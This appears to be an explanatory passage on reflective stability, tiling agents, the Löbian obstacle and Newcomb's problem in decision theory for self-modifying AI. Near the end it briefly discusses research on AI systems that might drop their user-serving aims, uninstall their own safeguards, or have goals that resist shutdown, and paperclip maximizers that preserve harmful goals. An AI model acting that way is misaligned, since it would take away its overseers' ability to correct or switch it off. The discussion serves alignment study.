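Löb's theorem also causes trouble for an agent that has no successor and makes only one choice. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and cares only about how much money it gets. Demski and Garrabrant use the problem to show how hard it is for an agent to reason about acts it won't take. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, it can't use the usual formula to calculate the probability of an outcome given that it does, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

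An agent that works by proof can go wrong even though it never divides by zero. Suppose it has access to its own code and the code of its small world, in which it gets whichever bill it takes. It searches for a proof of any statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it proves one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

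This looks safe, because taking the $10 doesn't lead to a smaller payoff. But let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". With a long enough search, the following happens:

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent will find it, see that 5 is greater than 0, and take the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the $10, so the "if" part is false.
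4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's theory can prove this by following lines 1 to 3.
5. By Löb's theorem, the theory therefore proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent takes the $5 because it can prove that taking the $10 would bring it nothing, and it can prove that only because it takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Searching for longer doesn't help, because the agent still finds the proof.

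The program is arguably biased, because it takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 only by default. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" here. They also consider an agent that looks for any proof about the outcomes of its actions and then takes the action with the better outcome. This agent's choice depends on the order in which it searches for proofs, which is a poor basis for choosing between $5 and $10.

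The agent with the two bills never proves anything false. Its theory can be sound, and P is a true statement about what the agent does. A stronger theory wouldn't help, because the same argument works in any theory that can describe the two programs. The agent needs a better account of what would have happened if it had taken the $10. A1, by contrast, could approve A0 if its theory were stronger than A0's.

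Gloria avoids the problem because her table already lists $5 for one choice and $10 for the other. An agent that has to derive its table by proof lacks this protection. Rewriting itself is also an action, so a spurious proof could in principle convince the agent that a useful rewrite is worthless. The agent would then keep a bad algorithm even though it neither values that algorithm nor doubts the successor's reasoning.

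### Cooperation by proof

Löb's theorem can also help two programs cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma when each can read the other's code. Each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. The programs can't decide by running each other, because each run would start another and neither would ever finish.

Both programs cooperate if their searches are long enough, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. This is known as Löbian cooperation. To see why it happens, let C be the statement "both programs cooperate", and suppose that C has a proof. Each program will then find a proof that the other cooperates, and will cooperate in response, which makes C true. This reasoning can be carried out in the theory in which they search, so the theory proves "if C has a proof, then C is true". By Löb's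 theorem, it also proves C.

Each program needs only a proof about a single act, which it can check itself, so it doesn't have to trust the other's future conclusions. If the formal theory is sound, a program of this kind also can't be exploited by one that always defects, because there is no proof that such an opponent will cooperate. The program can play without proving that the theory is sound.

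The Löbian obstacle involves the same conditional, "if P has a proof, then P is true", but A1 needs it to rely on whatever A0 might prove about the registers, and nothing in A0's code can make a statement of arithmetic true. In the five-and-ten problem and in Löbian cooperation, the programs' own code makes the conditional true, because the programs respond to a proof by doing what it describes. Löb's theorem then produces a proof that they can act on. A designer who found a way for A1 to trust A0 could still build an agent that takes the $5, and preventing spurious proofs would not explain how A1 could trust A0.

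## Texts that use one term for both, and what this hides

Newcomb's problem and Löb's theorem can each stop an agent from approving a copy of itself. Writers who care only about whether the agent approves the copy often give both failures the same name. Most do so on purpose, and this doesn't weaken their arguments. But one encyclopedia entry switches from one problem to the other partway through its argument.

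### One test, different reasons for failing it

Under the broad test, a decision system is reflectively consistent if it can approve similar systems. A satisficer is the usual example of a system that passes, and a CDT agent is the usual example of one that fails, though it fails only if it expects something like Newcomb's problem.

| Agent | Does it approve a copy of itself? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
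| Satisficer | Yes, but it may also approve a maximizer | The copy's results are good enough |
| Paperclip maximizer | Yes, and normally nothing but paperclip maximizers | Any other agent would make fewer paperclips |
| CDT agent expecting the Predictor | No | A one-boxing successor would earn more |
| A1, which acts only on proofs in T | No | T doesn't prove that the copy is safe |

The CDT agent knows what its copy would do and wants something better, whereas A1 doesn't object to its copy but can't find the proof its rule requires.

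Definitions can also disagree when they deal only with an agent's attitude to its own choices. In *Reflective Inconsistency*, Academian and Dixon-Luinenburg count an agent as inconsistent if it later thinks that what it knew at the time should have stopped it. For example, someone pays $5 on Tuesday for a coin toss that pays $6 on heads. The bet is worth only $3 on average, and on Wednesday he says he should have known better. A CDT agent that has taken both boxes in Newcomb's problem doesn't think it should have known better, even if it envies the one-boxers, so it passes this test. By Yudkowsky's 2010 definition, however, the agent is inconsistent if it anticipates the problem.

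In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) suggests that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. He argues that EDT violates a version of this principle and that CDT does not. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an EDT agent that takes only the opaque box can foresee that, once it looks inside, it will wish it had also taken the $1,000, whatever it finds. A CDT agent takes the $1,000 and has no such regret. Newcomb's problem therefore counts against EDT by this standard, though it counts against CDT by another, so the term "reflectively inconsistent" is unclear unless the writer says which standard applies.

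### Broad definitions chosen on purpose

Yudkowsky defines an agent as reflectively stable "in some regard", so the term can apply to any feature of how an agent thinks. He files his entry on it under Vingean reflection, but his two examples, the satisficer and the paperclip maximizer, would work just as well if the agents could foresee everything their successors would do.

This breadth is useful for asking which faults a self-improving AI would fix without help, as Yudkowsky does in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (2016). An AI might have trouble with general relativity, lose to people at poker or crash when it sees a picture of a dolphin. It would probably correct such faults as it improved, because they get in the way of almost any goal. It would not correct a desire for paperclips. Yudkowsky compares this to offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people.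 Gandhi refuses because he foresees that he would then kill people, which he doesn't want now.

Yudkowsky calls a property a reflectively consistent degree of freedom if AIs with different versions of it each want to keep their own, so designers can't count on self-improvement to fix it. Goals are his main example, but he thinks decision theories also qualify, because son of CDT and UDT both seem to approve of themselves. Prior probabilities qualify too. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger gets money out of an agent by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying for. An agent whose prior makes it fall for this may build successors with the same weakness.

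Yudkowsky's argument is about what an AI would *want* to keep, so it concerns self-endorsement throughout. It doesn't describe A1, which lacks only a proof.

Paul Christiano agreed in a comment that such faults won't fix themselves, but he preferred to build an AI that defers to human judgment. It could start with an imperfect decision theory and later adopt whichever one people would endorse after reflection. He thought designers would need ways to make an AI defer to human values anyway, and he wasn't convinced that the imperfect theory would cause a catastrophe in the meantime. Calling this AI simply stable or unstable would hide the fact that its deference is meant to last while its decision theory is meant to change.

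In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024), Lucassen, Henry and colleagues apply Yudkowsky's definition to language models. They call an AI's alignment reflectively stable if the AI would remain aligned to the same goals when it could modify itself. They ask whether AI systems need this kind of stability before people can safely leave research to them. Their definition doesn't involve Newcomb's problem or Löb's theorem.

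Lucassen and colleagues describe a danger that comes from planning. Suppose an assistant aims to help its user by repairing a program, and to repair the program by rewriting one function. If the rewrite isn't working, a good planner looks for another way to repair the program. They expect a capable agent to reconsider part of its plan whenever doing so would change what it does next. An agent with this habit might also reconsider the aim of helping its user, and drop it.

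They tested parts of this idea on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. In one experiment, a model had to start solving quadratic equations by factoring but would need to switch to the quadratic formula. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at intervals to ask whether it should switch, then compared its answers with the point where it did. They also looked for cycles in the models' preferences. Larger and more capable models stepped back to reconsider more, and their preferences were less stable. The evidence is thin because the tests were early and the models are now several generations old. The equation experiment also shows how a model changes tactics, which may be a poor guide to whether it would change its goals.

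In his call for collaborators, dated 1 November 2024 on LessWrong, Demski uses "reflective consistency" as another name for the tiling problem. He describes this as the problem of when one agent will choose to modify another, which covers both an agent that prefers a different decision rule and an agent that distrusts its successor's reasoning. He uses it to reject decision theories that would replace themselves and to study when people can justifiably trust AI systems. He has lost interest in the Löbian approach because he expects probabilistic results to be strong enough. "Tiling" in his recent work therefore has much less to do with proof than the term did in 2013.

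### A phrase with two meanings

In the discussion of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, one reply describes the long-term aim as a "reflective decision theory / tiling self-improving agent". The reply lists three problems that the paper states precisely, and Newcomb's problem isn't among them. The first is Löb's theorem, together with coherent quantified belief. The second is that probabilistic reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, which never happens in a formal proof. The third is that neither maximizing nor satisficing is a good enough rule for an agent with limited computing power.

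The slash is loose wording, but it makes some sense because an agent needs some rule for choosing before anyone can ask whether the rule tiles. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* says that no suitable rule is known for a limited agent. Such an agent cannot maximize, satisficing is too weak, and Schmidhuber's criterion for swapping one program for another leaves too much unspecified. So "reflective decision theory" in the reply seems to mean a decision rule that agents could pass on to their successors.

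In *Reflective decision theory*, a short encyclopedia entry, the phrase means a decision theory that doesn't lead to regret. The entry uses Newcomb's problem as its main example and then argues roughly as follows:

1. A CDT agent regrets its choice in Newcomb's problem.
2. A sufficiently powerful AI could avoid this by rewriting itself so that it is committed in advance to one choice.
3. To understand and build such an AI, people need a reflectively consistent decision theory.
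4. In particular, the AI needs reflective consistency to preserve friendly values through all its self-modifications.
5. Yudkowsky's TDT is a proposed solution.

The argument goes wrong at line 4. Suppose a CDT agent wants to raise money for a hospital and expects to meet the Predictor. It lacks self-endorsement and replaces itself with a one-boxer because the one-boxer will raise more money for the hospital. The new agent has the same values as the old one, so an agent can reject its own decision theory and still preserve its values.

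If "reflective consistency" in line 4 means successor trust instead, the line becomes plausible, because an AI that can't tell whether its successors will serve its goal may well lose that goal. But then line 5 doesn't offer a solution, so neither meaning fits both lines. An agent that runs TDT and takes one box still needs some way to establish that its successor's conclusions are true.

The entry calls TDT a solution to the problem of reflective decision theory, which a careful reader could take to mean only the problem of regret. It does not claim that TDT would preserve friendly values. radical_negative_one created an earlier version of the entry, *Reflective Decision Theory*, on LessWrong, and volunteers edited it several times without removing the step from Newcomb's problem to friendly values.

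This is the closest these texts come to a real confusion, and no research result depends on it. Yudkowsky's 2010 argument about CDT doesn't rely on proofs of safety, and his 2013 paper with Herreshoff doesn't claim that getting around Löb's theorem would justify a decision theory.

### From a decision theory to the whole program

*Why Reflective Stability is Important* conflates a different pair of things. It starts with an AI that has the best possible source code and so wouldn't rewrite itself, which means its designers could rely on what they had worked out about it. An AI with worse code might contain a loop that searches for useful programs and stops after 100 iterations. The designers may have proved that no malicious program can take over the system within that limit. If longer searches give better results, the AI may raise the limit to 1,000, and the proof would no longer apply.

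That is a good reason to care whether an AI will keep its code. But the post also suggests that people value decision theory because an AI with the best decision theory wouldn't rewrite itself. This doesn't follow, because an AI can be content with its decision theory without being content with the rest of its program. It could have an excellent decision theory and a badly chosen limit on its loop, and the decision theory might then lead it to raise the limit.

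The post offers this reasoning as a guess about why other people care, with a footnoted exception for an AI that will be punished unless it changes its code. It also suggests that an AI with a bad decision theory would immediately switch to a better one. A commenter objected that the bad theory might lead the AI to conclude, wrongly, that it already had the best one. Son of CDT shows that an AI can keep a bad theory without making a mistake. It keeps a rule that leaves it open to blackmail because, by its own standard, that rule is best.

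### Texts that keep the problems apart

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), MIRI's research agenda, gives each problem its own heading. The decision theory section is about how to work out what would happen if a deterministic agent did something that it isn't going to do. When an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its exact copy, for example, it can't cooperate while the copy defects. The answer is less clear for an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or that makes the same choice only 98% of the time. These difficulties would remain even if no agent ever built a successor.

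Under Vingean reflection, they ask how an agent can become highly confident in a smarter agent that reasons in a similar way. They compare a military drone with an artificial general running an entire war. Existing verification methods could ensure that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but the general would have to invent strategies that nobody had listed in advance. The Löbian obstacle appears in this second case, whether or not the successor would take one box in Newcomb's problem.

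Demski and Garrabrant also treat decision theory and delegation in separate chapters, although they insist that the two are parts of a single subject. Their wording is easy to misread because they use near-synonyms for different problems in the same chapter. They describe UDT as an appealing way to achieve "reflective consistency", and they use "reflective stability" for the problem of building a trustworthy successor that is smarter than its builder.

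Their argument is clearer than their vocabulary, and separating the two properties helps show why it matters. An updateless agent must choose its whole policy in advance. With two possible acts and 20 possible observations, it has 2^20 (1,048,576) policies to compare, while an agent that waits for the observation has only two acts to compare. UDT therefore gives the harder calculation to the earlier self, which usually knows less and has less computing power. A design that gains self-endorsement this way may have more trouble with successor trust, because the point of trusting a successor was to leave the difficult thinking to it.

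### The case for a single term

It is reasonable to use one term for both, because a designer who lets a program edit its own code wants to know whether the features she put there will survive. A safety rule is lost whether the program prefers not to have it or merely can't justify keeping it. In either case, the designer can ask whether the program would approve a successor like itself. This single test also lets her reject a design before she has identified everything wrong with it.

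Demski and Garrabrant add that the two subjects depend on each other. An agent needs some trust in its later self to decide well now, and it must understand what its acts cause in order to delegate well. Someone who notices that umbrellas and rain go together might carry an umbrella to make it rain. An agent could make the same kind of mistake when it tells a successor what to aim for, by choosing something that was correlated with its own goal in the past but doesn't cause it.

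These are good reasons to have a word for the result of the test. Similarly, "the car won't start" is useful even though it doesn't distinguish a flat battery from an empty tank. Such a description causes trouble only when someone fixes one problem and expects the other to be fixed too.

### Repairing the wrong part

The quantilizer, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss as a way to stop an AI from optimizing too hard, shows how this can happen. A maximizer picks the act with the highest estimated score, and that estimate may be badly wrong. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the best-scoring 1% of a range of acts that people trust on the whole. If the average error over the whole range is at most c, the expected overestimate for the act it picks is at most 100c, a guarantee that a maximizer lacks.

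Demski and Garrabrant doubt that quantilizers tile, because a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that also quantilize. It might build a maximizer, if that is among the best-scoring 1% of its options. Someone who knows "tiling" from the 2013 paper might suggest giving the quantilizer a better theory for its proofs, but that wouldn't give it a reason to prefer quantilizing, which is what it lacks.

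The opposite mistake is to treat a solution to the Löbian obstacle as support for a decision theory. A company that built the CDT agent with theory K could truthfully announce that its design had overcome the obstacle, because the agent can prove that a copy of itself is safe. But the agent would still want to become a one-boxer, so a copy wouldn't be the best thing for it to build.

Recent tiling results are also easy to misread. A result like the one proposed in *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* is about whether an agent prefers to rewrite itself. It doesn't give A1 the soundness schema that A1 needs, but this omission isn't a mistake.

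### Objections that don't carry over

Gibbard and Harper complain that the Predictor rewards irrationality. *Reflective decision theory* repeats the complaint as fact, although it recommends the theory of Yudkowsky, who rejects the complaint. A reader who accepts it and thinks that preserving an AI's values is part of the same problem might dismiss both as results of a game set up to reward irrationality.

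The unfairness complaint doesn't apply to the Löbian obstacle. In the register problem, anyone who writes 2 and 6 gets $20, whatever algorithm they use and whatever anyone expected them to write. No predictor studies A1 or pays it for being irrational. A1 still can't build A0, because T doesn't prove its own soundness schema. One can object that A1's rule is too strict, but that criticizes the agent's design, not the fairness of the problem.

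Doubts about formal proof are just as irrelevant to Newcomb's problem. Even if Löb's theorem doesn't affect real AI systems because they act without waiting for a proof, a CDT agent that learns everything from experience can see that one-boxers usually leave richer than two-boxers. If it can rewrite itself before the Predictor looks, it has a causal reason to become a one-boxer. A skeptic about Newcomb's problem needs a different argument, for example that AI systems will rarely meet good predictors.

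### Stable doesn't mean good

A paperclip maximizer could have both properties. It might use Gloria's rule and have excellent grounds for trusting its successors. It would then keep making paperclips, at everyone else's expense, through any number of rewrites. Fixing a flaw in its self-endorsement or its trust in its successors would only make it pursue that harmful goal more reliably.

Yudkowsky saw that the term could mislead. His entry on reflective stability ends with an unfinished note about readers who assume that stability is good. It also mentions people who want agents to be unstable, either because it seems bad for a paperclip maximizer to remain one or because they imagine causal decision theorists building something slightly saner than themselves. But an unstable agent doesn't necessarily change for the better, since a paperclip maximizer that lost its goal might start maximizing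 staples.

Lucassen and colleagues say that, all else equal, reflectively stable alignment is preferable, since it rules out an AI that uninstalls its own safeguards. That is true, but "alignment" already means that the goals are the right ones, and stability also makes a design with the wrong goals harder to correct. They also report that early work on expected-utility maximizers failed to find a utility function that was reflectively stable, indifferent to being shut down and still directed at some outside goal. Designers may therefore find it hard to combine stability with the ability to switch an AI off.

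### Questions to ask about a "reflectively stable" design

- **What stays the same?** It could be the goal, the decision rule, the theory the agent uses for proofs, a safety rule or the entire program. Christiano's AI would keep its deference to people and replace its decision theory.
- **Over which problems?** A CDT agent can be content with its algorithm until it expects to meet a predictor. An agent that does well against predictors may want to change once others can read its code.
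- **Which changes can it consider?** An agent that has never thought of a better algorithm, or can't work out what a rewrite would do, may stay as it is for that reason alone.
- **Does it merely accept successors like itself, or does it insist on them?** A satisficer merely accepts them.
- **If it rejects a copy, is that because it wants something better or because it can't show that the copy is safe?** Reliable information about how each successor would do can help to tell these apart.
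- **What supports its trust in a successor?** It may have worked out the successor's acts in advance, which won't be possible if the successor is much smarter. Otherwise it needs a proof, a record of past reliability or an assumption, and an assumption of trust needs its own defense.
- **Who benefits if it never changes?** For a paperclip maximizer, the answer is the paperclip maximizer.
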